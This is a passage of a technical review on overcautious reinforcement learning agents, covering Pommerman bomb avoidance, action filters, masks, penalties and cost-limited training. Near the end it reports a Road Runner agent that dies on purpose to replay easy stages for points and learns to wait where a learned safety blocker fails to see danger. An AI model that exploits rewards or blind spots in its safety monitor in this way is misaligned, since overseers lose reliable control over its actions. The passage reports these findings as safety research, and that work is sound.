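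Their remedy for the second error was to give a dead member of the winning team 0.5 points instead of the full point. This makes careless deaths less attractive, but it has a drawback, which RBC Borealis acknowledges. An agent that kills one opponent and dies fighting the other gets less than a partner that merely stayed alive. The team also cannot learn to sacrifice one member for a win. Correcting the reward for self-kills can therefore add to the pressure towards caution.

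*Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes behaviour that may be related. The students trained several agents with Skynet's code and found that all of them stopped laying bombs once their partner had died. They suspected that the team rewards caused this but could not eliminate the behaviour. They gave no bomb counts and ran no controlled test, so this evidence is anecdotal.

Skynet's scoring is one possible explanation. While its partner is alive, an agent that dies can still get 0.5 if the partner goes on to win. Once the partner is dead, a self-kill always loses the game, while surviving until time runs out scores 0. The last member of a team therefore has more to lose from each bomb. But these agents used Skynet's filter, which blocked many of the moves that lead to self-kills, so the remaining risk may have been too small to justify giving up bombs altogether. Their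 bombs were also safer in one respect, because there was no longer a partner to hit.

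## 2018 to 2024: removing the fatal moves and keeping the bomb

Placing bombs hurts an untrained agent more than it helps, because the agent does not escape the blasts. Several groups therefore used ordinary code to handle the escape, so the network only had to learn the rest of the game. Before each move, the code removes the actions that are certain to kill the agent, and the network chooses from those that remain. Gao and colleagues call this action pruning. The code that does it is called an *action filter*.

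### How a filter finds the fatal moves

At every step, Gao and colleagues' filter goes through the same routine:

1. Work out where each of the six actions would leave the agent, and add a new bomb to the board if the action is to lay one.
2. From that cell, find the shortest walk to a cell outside every blast. The number of steps is the cell's *safety value*, which is 0 if no bomb covers the cell.
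3. Among the bombs that do cover the cell, find the one that will explode first and count the steps left on it.
4. Keep the action only if that bomb has more steps left than the walk needs.

A walk also counts as safe if it reaches a cell after the flames there have burnt out.

In the upper left corner from the random-walk calculation, the nearest safe cells are two steps from the bomb. The filter lets the agent stand still until three steps remain before the explosion. Standing still then would leave two, which is no more than the agent needs to reach safety. The agent must therefore step onto one of the two neighbouring cells, and every permitted move from there takes it out of the blast. An agent that chose at random among the permitted moves would always survive this bomb, whereas an unfiltered one dies 38 per cent of the time.

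The same routine decides whether the agent may lay a bomb, using a hand-written form of selective avoidance. It allows a bomb if an escape exists, even if the agent would not have found it alone. A clumsy agent may therefore lay a bomb on open ground, because the filter will keep removing wrong moves until the agent is out of danger. In a dead end with no way out in time, the filter removes the option to lay a bomb.

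If the whole board is visible and neither bombs nor opponents move, the filter never removes the best move. In real games, however, an opponent can step into the escape route or kick a bomb, and in team mode each agent sees only part of the board. Gao and colleagues suggest treating unseen cells as walls. This can make the filter too strict, because it rules out escapes through those cells, but also too lenient, because it ignores any bombs in them.

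With the filter, PPO learned to kill motionless opponents, which it had failed to do without one. An agent that had learned only to hide could not have beaten them. Gao and colleagues then tested the trained networks, which had never faced an opponent that moved or laid a bomb, against SimpleAgent in three trials of 100 games for each mode. Alone against three SimpleAgents, a network won 40 to 43 games per trial and lost 41 to 48, while a player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25. In team mode it won 65 to 76. Some of these wins were probably unearned, because SimpleAgents often blow themselves up.

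### Rules that also forbid good bombs

The Skynet team entered the 2018 competition with a simpler filter. The filter and the network together took about 3 milliseconds per move, against a limit of 100. The filter treated moving bombs as stationary, and it used two fixed rules to decide whether to allow a new bomb, without searching for an escape. The first rule forbade placing a bomb within range of an earlier one. The second forbade placing a bomb when the partner was fewer steps away than the sum of the two players' blast strengths.

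At the start of a game, that sum is 4. A partner on a diagonally adjacent cell is two steps away, so the filter forbids the bomb. But flames spread only in straight lines and would miss the partner unless it walked into them. Gao and colleagues called these rules crude and thought a look-ahead search might do better.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for how strict a filter should be when it relies on imperfect estimates of action values. If every estimate is within β of the true value under the best possible play, the filter should remove an action only if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. The best action always survives, because its own estimate is at most β too low and a rival's is at most β too high. Any surviving action is at most 4β worse than the best.

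For example, suppose a bomb is worth 0.18 and standing still is worth 0, with estimates that can be off by 0.1. The estimates might then be 0.08 for the bomb and 0.10 for standing still. A filter that kept only the action with the higher estimate would remove the bomb, but one with the margin of 0.2 would keep it. However, the second filter may also keep an action that is really 0.4 worse than the best. A designer who cannot accept that risk has to either improve the estimates or narrow the margin, which will remove some good bombs.

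Filters have helped in other games too. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote one-step safety rules for four Atari games and a small road-crossing game, such as not moving up when a car is directly above. They compared plain DQN with a version that filtered only its random exploratory moves and another that filtered every move. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best training scores were 2,780 for plain DQN, 3,558 with only exploratory moves filtered and 3,820 with every move filtered. Both filtered versions beat plain DQN in all five games and died less often.

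Deaths fell less in some games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent may have to look several steps ahead to avoid a trap. Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which playing safely is largely the same as playing well, and they acknowledge that an agent may sometimes need an unsafe action to reach the highest score. Their results show that filtering can speed up learning, but they are a poor test of how much a filter hurts performance when the risky action is also the winning one.

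### Teaching the network to escape

Kartal and colleagues trained an agent to imitate a tree search so that it could later play without one. Their system, PI-A3C (for "planner imitation"), ran on 24 processors, each playing a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. On most processors the network chose the moves, as in ordinary A3C, but on one or more a tree search chose each move after playing out a fixed number of short random continuations, called rollouts. The training loss for the search's games included an extra term, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the search's move. Reducing this term makes the network more likely to choose the same moves as the search.

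The network learned faster than with ordinary A3C against both a motionless opponent and the game's rule-based player. Kartal and colleagues scored only the games in which the network chose its own moves, so the improvement reflects the network's own play, not moves chosen by the search.

Agents learned faster from a search with 75 rollouts per move than from one with 150, although more rollouts generally give better moves. Kartal and colleagues suggest that the quicker search supplies more demonstrations early on, so the other processors begin to explore safely sooner. Three processors searching with 150 rollouts did about as well as one with 75, which fits this explanation. Using six processors instead of three brought no further gain. Each curve averages only three runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, a weaker search may well be enough for learning to escape a bomb, since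 looking a short way ahead already reveals most fatal moves.

An agent can also learn by imitating another player. *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues, 2019) recorded 50,000 games between SimpleAgents and trained a network to predict their moves. The network picked up SimpleAgent's faults, including careless deaths and a habit of stepping back and forth between two cells, but it did lay bombs.

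Meisheri and colleagues then trained two versions of this network with PPO, for 100,000 games each. The version with no further help stopped laying bombs, even to clear wood, and so stayed in its own quarter of the board. It died by accident less often than SimpleAgent, but most of its few wins came from opponents killing themselves or from its partner's play. Many learners in the earlier experiments may never have used bombs well, but this one had a working habit of laying them before ordinary training removed it.

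The assisted version kept laying bombs. After a period that trained only its value estimates, it played 10,000 games against motionless opponents, 20,000 against SimpleAgents that could not lay bombs, and 60,000 against ordinary SimpleAgents. Its partner blew itself up at the start of each game so that the agent could not collect rewards for the partner's work. A filter replaced moves that led into a blast in 30 per cent of the games, and another routine broke up the back-and-forth stepping in 10 per cent. Because the two versions differed in all these ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference kept the agent laying bombs.

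Meisheri and colleagues also switched off PPO's bonus for keeping the policy random, because it made the network forget the skills it had copied. With A3C, where the agent started untrained, a similar bonus may have helped it to keep trying bombs.

Shelke, Meisheri and Khadilkar (2021), in *School of hard knocks*, tested the effect of opponent order more carefully. They trained six learners with plain PPO and the same rewards, changing only the schedule of opponents. Each learner started from a copy of SimpleAgent and had a budget of 100,000 games. A learner received credit for a kill only if its own bomb killed the opponent within its view, which removed much of the reward for opponents' mistakes.

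A learner that met four kinds of opponent almost from the start later won 62 per cent of its games against a SimpleAgent team with an action filter. One that first played 20,000 games against motionless opponents won 64 per cent, but one that played 60,000 such games won only 42 per cent. The short easy phase did no harm, but the long one used up games the learner needed for harder opponents. All six learners could already lay bombs, so the result does not show that a complete beginner can skip the easy phase.

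Their skill with bombs was also fairly narrow. When Shelke and colleagues gave the learner with mixed opponents three, five or eight bombs at the start of a game instead of one, its average win rate fell from 68 per cent to 58, 43 and 8 per cent respectively. In recordings, agents with extra bombs laid them readily early in the game and often trapped themselves.

### Making early mistakes cheap

Navocado, the best learning agent of 2018, used a different set of actions. Its network chose either to lay a bomb or to head for one of the 121 cells, and a route-finding program worked out the steps. According to *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, Navocado's designers wanted to keep it from settling on never laying bombs. An untrained network that chose evenly among these 122 options would lay a bomb once in 122 choices instead of once in six. To escape a blast, it had to keep choosing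 the same safe cell rather than discover the whole series of steps.

Training began with a discount factor of 0.5, which the designers raised gradually. At 0.5, a death counts for about a thousandth of its full weight when the agent lays the bomb ten steps earlier, and for half when the agent is one step from the flames. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the last steps before the death and hardly at all on laying the bomb. This may partly explain why agents with a low discount factor tended to learn quick reactions, such as escaping from explosions, before anything else.

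Agents that had not learned early to lay bombs next to wood never learned it later, even after the designers restored the original discount, though they could still learn advanced skills such as kicking bombs. This is an informal observation rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the hot stove effect.

Huynh and colleagues went further and made early self-kills free. They combined a reward *e* for exploring, which covers picking up items and placing bombs, with a reward *R* for the game's result, which includes the penalty for dying:

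*r* = α*e* + (1 − α)*R*, where α = 1 − tanh(1.2*x*).

Here *x* is the average number of opponents that die per game, from 0 to 2. At *x* = 0, α is 1 and a self-kill carries no penalty. The penalty has 54 per cent of its full weight at half a death per game and 83 per cent at one death per game. The agent therefore learns to handle bombs while there is no penalty for mistakes, and the penalty grows as opponents begin to die.

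The agent first faced motionless opponents, then opponents that moved and dodged bombs, and finally opponents that also placed bombs. It advanced to the next stage when it won 55 per cent of its games. When it met the dodging opponents, its results dropped, so α rose again and the reward for placing bombs regained its weight. When α instead declined on a fixed schedule, the agent got stuck at this stage. Huynh and colleagues note that a better schedule might have worked, but a designer would have had to find it by hand.

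After a further stage of self-play, the agent won 98.85 per cent of its games against SimpleAgent, 96.23 per cent against Skynet and 88.33 per cent against Navocado. The training system that Huynh and colleagues describe has no action filter, so an agent can evidently learn to use bombs well without one. The agent did much worse against six opponents that search ahead during the game or exchange messages with their partners. It won 30 per cent of its games against dypm, which searches ahead, and less than 9 per cent against each of the other five.

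### The weak player that improved by bombing less

A player can gain a lot by laying fewer bombs, even without learning. CautiousAgent is a version of SimpleAgent that bombs only when a kill is certain. The Skynet agents won about 70 per cent of their games against SimpleAgent but only about 10 per cent against CautiousAgent. Gao and colleagues report that many of the other games against CautiousAgent ended in draws, and that in others the challenger died.

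Laying fewer bombs accounts for part of this. If each bomb carries a 5 per cent risk of killing the player that lays it, a player that lays eight per game kills itself in 34 per cent of its games, compared with 5 per cent for a player that lays one. The rule also gives opponents fewer chances to trap the player on its own bomb.

But the rule also forbids harmless bombs that would only clear wood. So two CautiousAgent teams would presumably never meet, and every game between them would be a draw unless the outer walls closed in.

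Meisheri and colleagues tested four versions of SimpleAgent that differed only in whether they had a filter and whether they were allowed to lay bombs. Comparing them helps isolate the effect of safer bombing. Each version played about 1,000 games against the researchers' assisted PPO team, which had its own filter switched on.

| Version of SimpleAgent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
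| Ordinary | 7.9% | 29.8% | 62.2% |
| No bombs | 8.1% | 33.5% | 58.3% |
| Action filter | 16.7% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Action filter and no bombs | 16.0% | 33.3% | 50.7% |

The filter doubled SimpleAgent's wins and reduced its losses by ten percentage points. Forbidding bombs had little effect with or without the filter. A team without bombs can win only when both opponents die from their own team's bombs or from the board itself. Such a team still won about as often as a team with bombs, which shows that SimpleAgent gained little from using them.

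The drawback of removing bombs was easier to see against the six learners that Shelke and colleagues trained. On average, SimpleAgent with a filter won 14 per cent of its games against them, drew 30 per cent and lost 56 per cent. Without bombs, it lost less often (45 per cent) but also won less often (8 per cent), and it drew 47 per cent.

Which team played better depends on the value of a draw. With a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the team without bombs averaged −0.37 and the team with bombs −0.42. If a draw counts as a loss, as it does in the usual Pommerman simulator, the team with bombs did better, averaging −0.72 against −0.83. The two teams have equal averages when a draw is worth about −0.3. Gao and colleagues did not report CautiousAgent's wins and draws separately, so the same calculation isn't possible for it.

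### What the network knows once the filter is gone

Gao and colleagues hoped that designers could remove the filter once an agent had learned the basics, so that its crude rules would no longer limit the agent's strategy. Tests by Meisheri and colleagues suggest that this would have weakened their agent. Their PPO team won 62 per cent of its games against SimpleAgent and lost 8 per cent with the filter, but won 35 per cent and lost 38 per cent without it. Against motionless opponents, which cannot kill anyone, the team lost 0.3 per cent of games with the filter and 14 per cent without it.

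The network that had only copied SimpleAgent had the same weakness, though it had never trained with a filter. Turning the filter on raised its wins against SimpleAgent from 33 to 60 per cent and cut its losses from 42 to 10 per cent. So PPO training with a part-time filter taught the network very little about how to escape, but did not make it any worse at escaping.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, ran a cleaner test in a small strategy game. Their agent had to choose a unit and order it to gather resources. A filter called a mask removed units it could not command from the agent's choices. With the mask, agents reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. When they removed the mask after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4 on the larger ones, because the agents kept trying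 to command units that weren't there. This mistake only wastes a step, whereas one wrong step in Pommerman can be fatal.

Their analysis also explains why a masked agent learns nothing about the moves it cannot make. Suppose four actions have a probability of 0.25 each. A mask that removes one of them raises the others to 0.33. Training then adjusts the scores behind these probabilities, but the adjustment for the masked action is exactly zero, so the network is not pushed towards or away from that action.

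In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) asked more generally what an agent learns when something else can override its choices. The answer depends on the learning algorithm. Evolution strategies keep whichever policies score best with the overrides in place, so training doesn't penalize a dangerous move that an override always corrects. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates its estimates from the action actually carried out and assumes the best choice afterwards. Langlois and Everitt proved that it ends up with the policy that would be best without any overrides.

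This learner's guarantee does not apply behind a perfect filter, because the proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every situation repeatedly. A perfect filter blocks every fatal move, so the agent cannot learn from experience that these moves are fatal. A filter that works only part of the time, like Meisheri and colleagues', lets the agent learn this about some moves, but the agent sometimes dies in training.

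Another option is to block the move and penalise the attempt. In Abel and colleagues' method, an agent that tries a catastrophic action stays where it is and receives a large negative reward, so it learns to avoid the action without causing the damage. They tested this in a ball-catching game with a penalty for moving too fast. An agent trained without blocking had nearly caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total return over that period was about five times worse.

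Penalizing agents for attempting invalid actions can bring back the original problem, however. Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask and deducted points for each invalid choice. On the smallest map, agents reached the full return of 40 with a deduction of 0.01. With a deduction of 1, they stopped making invalid choices but gathered nothing.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identified a mechanism that can produce such results. A network computes an action's score in every situation from shared features. If the action is a mistake wherever the agent has been so far, each update lowers its score there and, through the shared features, in places the agent has not yet reached. Let there be *n* actions that start out equally likely. By the time the agent first reaches a place where the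 action is right, the action's probability there is at most

e^(−*K*)/*n*,

where *K* is the sum of the suppression that all the earlier updates passed on. With six actions and *K* = 3, the probability is below 1 per cent. A bonus for a random policy puts a floor under it but does not remove the suppression.

This is a mathematical version of class-level avoidance. The proof applies to networks whose last layer is linear, and it assumes that the features of the old and new situations overlap. Zabounidis and colleagues found this overlap in the deep networks they measured. Their main examples are actions that are useless in the wrong place but not deadly, such as trying to descend where there is no staircase. Placing a bomb meets the same condition if it does more harm than good wherever an untrained agent has tried it.

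A mask prevents the suppression but leaves the network unable to recognise when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore kept the mask during training and also trained the network to predict, from its observations, which actions the mask would allow. When these predictions replaced the mask in play, the agent scored 43.2, against 43.9 with the true mask. The scores of networks trained with a mask but without the prediction task collapsed when the mask was removed. The method worked best when training gave more weight to the prediction errors that would most change the agent's choices. An error about a rarely valid action can stop the agent from using it in the one place where it is needed, while an error about an ordinary step does little harm.

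## 2017 to 2026: penalties, cost limits and agents that stop moving

An action filter works only if its designer can write down which moves are dangerous. That is fairly easy for bombs on a grid but much harder for a robot hand or a car in traffic, so designers often let the agent learn from experience what to avoid. Some subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. Others set a limit on harm and train the agent to earn as much reward as it can within it. Both methods have produced agents that hardly move.

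### A fixed penalty

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) explained why a penalty is hard to set. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. A designer may know how much harm is tolerable, say one collision in a thousand trips, but no formula turns that figure into a penalty, so the only way to check a penalty is to train an agent with it.

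A severe penalty doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) treated certain events in Atari games as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The penalty in Pong was larger than the best total score an agent could reach, yet the agent never completely stopped making that move. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger no longer sees examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The hot stove effect also involves a lack of new experience, but it preserves a mistaken estimate instead of erasing a correct one.

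### A limit on harm

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps reward and harm apart. Besides the reward, the agent receives a *cost*, such as 1 for each collision. Let *R*(π) be the expected return of a policy π, *C*(π) its expected total cost and *d* the *cost limit*, the most expected harm that the agent is allowed. The problem is then to

maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*.

Ray and colleagues proposed this as the standard form for safe exploration, partly because a designer can state *d* directly. Researchers still use it, for example in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

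Many algorithms solve the problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is a penalty per unit of cost that changes during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The agent learns to maximise

*R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*),

and from time to time the algorithm replaces λ with

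max(0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *d*)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

In principle, this can get a stationary agent moving again, because its cost is zero and the penalty starts to fall. But this may take a long time. Suppose that η is 0.01, the limit is 10, and a clumsy agent has a cost of 20 for 50 updates. The multiplier rises by 5. If the agent then stops moving, the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update and takes another 50 updates to return to its earlier value. With a limit of 0.1, a fall of 5 would take 5,000 updates, unless the designer also chose a larger step size. With a limit of 0, the multiplier would never fall, whatever the step size, because no agent can have a cost below zero.

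Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how this delay makes agents swing between behaving unsafely while the multiplier is still small and being too cautious once it has grown large. They add a correction that applies only while the agent is over the limit, so the method relies less on the slow multiplier.

### When an agent cannot tell the risks apart

The right penalty or limit doesn't help an agent that can't recognise danger. Suppose an action earns 0.1 per use and harm subtracts 1. The risk of harm per use is 0.02 in 80 per cent of situations and 0.6 in the other 20 per cent. The action's expected value is 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 in the safer situations and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 in the dangerous ones. An agent that can tell them apart acts only in the safer ones and earns an average of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 per situation.

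An agent that cannot tell them apart faces the average risk everywhere:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.136.

This is more than the 0.1 that the action earns, so the agent never acts. It misses out on 0.064 per situation, although the action is worth using four times out of five.

Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem:

| Penalty for harm | Agent that can tell the risks apart | Agent that cannot |
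|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | Always acts | Always acts |
| 0.17 to 0.74 | Acts in the safer 80% | Always acts |
| 0.74 to 5 | Acts in the safer 80% | Never acts |
| Above 5 | Never acts | Never acts |

The first agent avoids the action selectively over a wide range of penalties. The second switches from always acting to never acting at a penalty of about 0.74 (0.1/0.136), and no penalty makes it selective. A cost limit doesn't help it either. If the second agent were limited to the 0.016 units of harm per situation that the first causes, it could act in only 12 per cent of situations, picked blindly. Its average reward, before any penalty, would be 0.012 per situation, compared with 0.08 for the first agent.

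Even poor information would help a great deal. Let *m* be the share of dangerous situations that the agent mistakes for safer ones, and *f* the share of safer ones that it mistakes for dangerous. If it acts wherever it sees no danger, it earns

0.064(1 − *f*) − 0.1*m*

per situation. With no false alarms, this is positive as long as *m* is below 0.64. An agent that recognises little more than a third of the dangerous situations should already start using the action again.

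### Pacing up and down on an island

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a small game called Island Navigation, in which a robot has to reach a goal and breaks if it steps into the water. They also gave the agent its distance from the nearest water. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues tested how much this distance matters. They made four versions of the island and picked one at random for each attempt, so that an agent could not just memorise a route. All their DQN agents saw a picture of the whole island, but only some also received the distance.

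Without the distance, the agent gave low values to every position. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100 steps ran out. The game has no action for standing still, so this was the closest it could come to doing nothing. With the distance, the agent gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells farther inland, and it learned to reach the goal.

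Mani and colleagues attribute the failure to primacy bias: early in training, the agent often falls into the water, and the penalties lower its estimates so much that it stops exploring. But both kinds of agent explored widely at first, so early penalties alone don't explain the difference. It also mattered whether the network could connect the penalties with the right cells. The picture showed where the water was, but the network had not learned to use that information.

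Another remedy for primacy bias is to reset the network during training. When Mani and colleagues tried this, the agent failed far more often during training and hardly performed better. A reset removes justified caution along with the excessive caution, so the agent has to fall into the water again to relearn it.

In most tasks, nobody can supply the distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. After each attempt, their program labels every position with the number of steps the agent took from there before harm occurred. The network learns to predict the probabilities of different step counts, and the agent receives these probabilities along with its usual observations.

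They added this network to several algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at each update. The tasks were turning a pen with a simulated robot hand, driving in traffic, and two exercises in which a small robot must avoid hazards while reaching a target (PointGoal1) or pressing the right button (PointButton1).

| Task | Result with CPO | With danger estimates | Harm with CPO | With danger estimates |
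|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | return 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 |
| Driving | 9% success | 47% | total cost 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 | return 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| PointButton1 | return 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 |

The harm figures cover all of training. Results varied a lot between the five runs of each experiment, but average performance rose and average harm fell in all four tasks. The estimates helped even more when danger was harder to see. On PointGoal1 with camera images instead of distance readings, they raised CPO's return from 2.5 to 8.1.

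Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss distant dangers. When an agent enters a long one-way track that ends in disaster, the network rates its position as safe because the disaster is many steps away, even though the agent can no longer escape.

### The hand that did not move

In the same paper, Mani and colleagues trained the robot hand with CPO under several cost limits. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per attempt, so a limit of 0.01 allows one drop in a hundred attempts. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also became worse at turning it. At 0.01, the hand learned nothing about the task and did not move.

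The slow multiplier cannot explain this result, because CPO does not carry its penalty over from one update to the next. A simpler explanation is that a beginner turning a pen drops it much more often than once in a hundred attempts. The limit required a skilled hand's low drop rate from the start of training, and a beginner could meet it only by keeping still. Mani and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 in their main experiments because agents also failed to learn with a limit of 0.

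### The path the agent never tried

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case where the best allowed policy is known. In GuardedMaze, an agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The long path always has a cost of 4. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the agent cannot see the guard in advance.

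With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short path has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, just within the limit of 5. An agent that considers only the average should take it, and one such agent did so in every run. A risk-averse agent must keep the average cost of its worst 5 per cent of games within the limit. On the short path, all of those games have a guard and their average cost is 20, so the agent should take the long path.

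The agent often took neither path. WCSAC, the risk-averse algorithm, learned the long path in only 6 of 10 runs, and in 3 of 10 when the chance of a guard was 10 per cent. Staying away from the goal was a poor choice even for a cautious agent. An agent loses a point on each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal, so one that never arrives scores about −32, while even the slowest successful one scores −16. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and did not explore it enough to correct the mistake.

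Their remedy, ORAC, uses several networks to estimate the reward and the cost of each action. Where the estimates differ, the agent assumes while exploring that the reward is higher and the cost lower than the average estimate. Suppose two networks estimate the cost of the long path at 4 and 8. The average, 6, is over the limit, and the standard deviation is 2. In the maze, ORAC subtracts twice the standard deviation from the average, which gives 2, so the agent tries the path and learns that the true cost is 4. The adjustment disappears as the estimates converge. The bonus for neglected actions that Haupt and Narayanan tested works on a similar principle.

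With ORAC, the agent learned the long path in all 10 runs at the higher guard probability and in 8 of 10 at the lower one. For both algorithms, McCarthy and colleagues had put a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long path.

They reported returns and costs for three other tasks, but not for the maze. The third task, CityLearn, involves keeping a building comfortable while saving electricity and preparing for power cuts. Each percentage is the share of the worst episodes that the agent had to keep within the limit.

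| Task | Return, WCSAC | Return, ORAC | Mean cost, WCSAC | Mean cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | −1,418 | −1,299 | 623 | 630 |

The differences on the two robot tasks are small compared with the variation between runs. WCSAC was not stuck on these tasks, so optimism had much less to correct than in the maze.

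### A price worth paying, or a failure to learn?

An agent that does nothing may be following the best policy its limit allows. In the worked example, every use of the action carries some risk, so with a limit of 0 even an agent that recognises danger perfectly must never take that action. A designer who wants the agent to act has to raise the limit. With a limit of 0.016, the same agent could act in all the safer situations. If it still does nothing, it has failed to learn, and raising the limit further would permit more harm without fixing the cause.

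The best evidence of a learning failure is another policy that earns more without causing more harm. GuardedMaze has such a policy by design. The danger estimates improved returns while reducing harm, which is similar evidence. The motionless hand is harder to judge because nobody has shown that a policy can turn the pen while dropping it only once in a hundred attempts.

Spoor and colleagues measured how much return agents lose under a tighter cost limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 different fixed penalties and plotted return against cost. On PointGoal1, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return from the best fixed penalty from 23.8 to 5.8. On PointCircle1, the same change reduced it only from 45.2 to 43.4. The return lost by allowing less harm can therefore depend heavily on the task.

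The limit may not fully explain even the steep drop on PointGoal1, because the curve shows results for only one learning algorithm, PPO. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on a PointGoal task with a limit of 25. Their own had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while an older one had a return of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. The older algorithm's return was about a quarter as high even though it caused slightly more harm, so the limit cannot explain its low return.

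An agent can also have a low cost because it has not yet learned enough to incur a higher one. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports this for simulated robots that several learners control together. After a million steps, two of the comparison methods had costs close to zero because their robots were still moving slowly.

Several methods from 2026 are designed to explore more while staying within the cost limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to a known cautious policy when it is about to reach the limit, and tries riskier behaviour in a learned simulation. The paper also illustrates how an agent that searches only among policies it already knows to be safe can miss the best policy that meets the limit. The method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) is optimistic,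 like ORAC, but takes smaller exploratory steps where a full step would exceed the limit.

According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), agents that underestimate cost often break the cost limit during training, even when a good safe policy exists. ORAC underestimates uncertain costs on purpose, and McCarthy and colleagues say it does not guarantee safety while the agent is learning. It therefore suits a simulator better than a real machine.

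When exploration is too dangerous, an agent can learn from recorded data. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) trained several policies this way, from one that only maximizes reward to one that only minimizes cost. At each step, every policy proposes an action. The system discards any action whose expected future cost, added to the cost so far, would exceed the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every action is discarded, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost.

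For example, with a limit of 5, the system can choose an action with an expected cost of 2 when the cost so far is 1, but not when it is 4. The agent becomes more careful as it approaches the limit, but it doesn't give up the action permanently. One version stayed within the limit on 34 of 38 tasks. But the method depends on accurate cost estimates. If the estimates for one kind of action are too high in every situation, the system will reject all actions of that kind.

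### When giving up the whole class is right

Class-level avoidance is correct when an agent cannot tell safe uses of an action from dangerous ones. In the worked example, an agent that sees only the average risk would lose 0.036 per situation by acting, so it is right to refrain. Similarly, the short path in GuardedMaze is harmless in 85 per cent of games, but the agent cannot see which ones, so a risk-averse agent should never take it. If the agent could see the guard, it should take the short path whenever the way was clear. The designer then has to decide whether a sensor that provides better information is worth its cost. In the worked example, perfect information is worth at most 0.064 per situation, so if a sensor costs more than that, the agent should go on avoiding the action.

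The case for avoiding the action is even stronger when the harm is permanent. In the safer situations, the agent can expect to use the action 50 times, including the first harmful use, and to earn 5 points in total. If the harm takes away more than 5 points, as the loss of an expensive robot might, the action is not worth using even for an agent that recognises danger perfectly.

Permanent harm also rules out learning by trial and error. Saunders and colleagues point out that a trial-and-error learner cannot find out that an action is catastrophic without trying it or something similar. In their experiment, a person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic move. A network trained on those decisions then took over. In Pong, the network blocked every catastrophe, and the agent still mastered the game.

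Road Runner, in which the player flees from a coyote, was harder. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy part of the game and earn more points. After 16 million frames, one agent learned to wait for the coyote in a corner of the screen where the network did not recognise the danger. After Saunders and colleagues corrected mistakes in the training examples, deaths became rare but did not stop. A selective rule has to cover every dangerous case, and a learning agent may find the ones it misses. A rule against the whole class of actions has fewer such gaps.

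But the rule should cover only irreversible harm. Ray and colleagues object to the idea that an agent is safe if it can undo all its actions, because this forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A Pommerman agent cannot rebuild a wooden wall it has blown up, but it usually has to blow up some walls to win.

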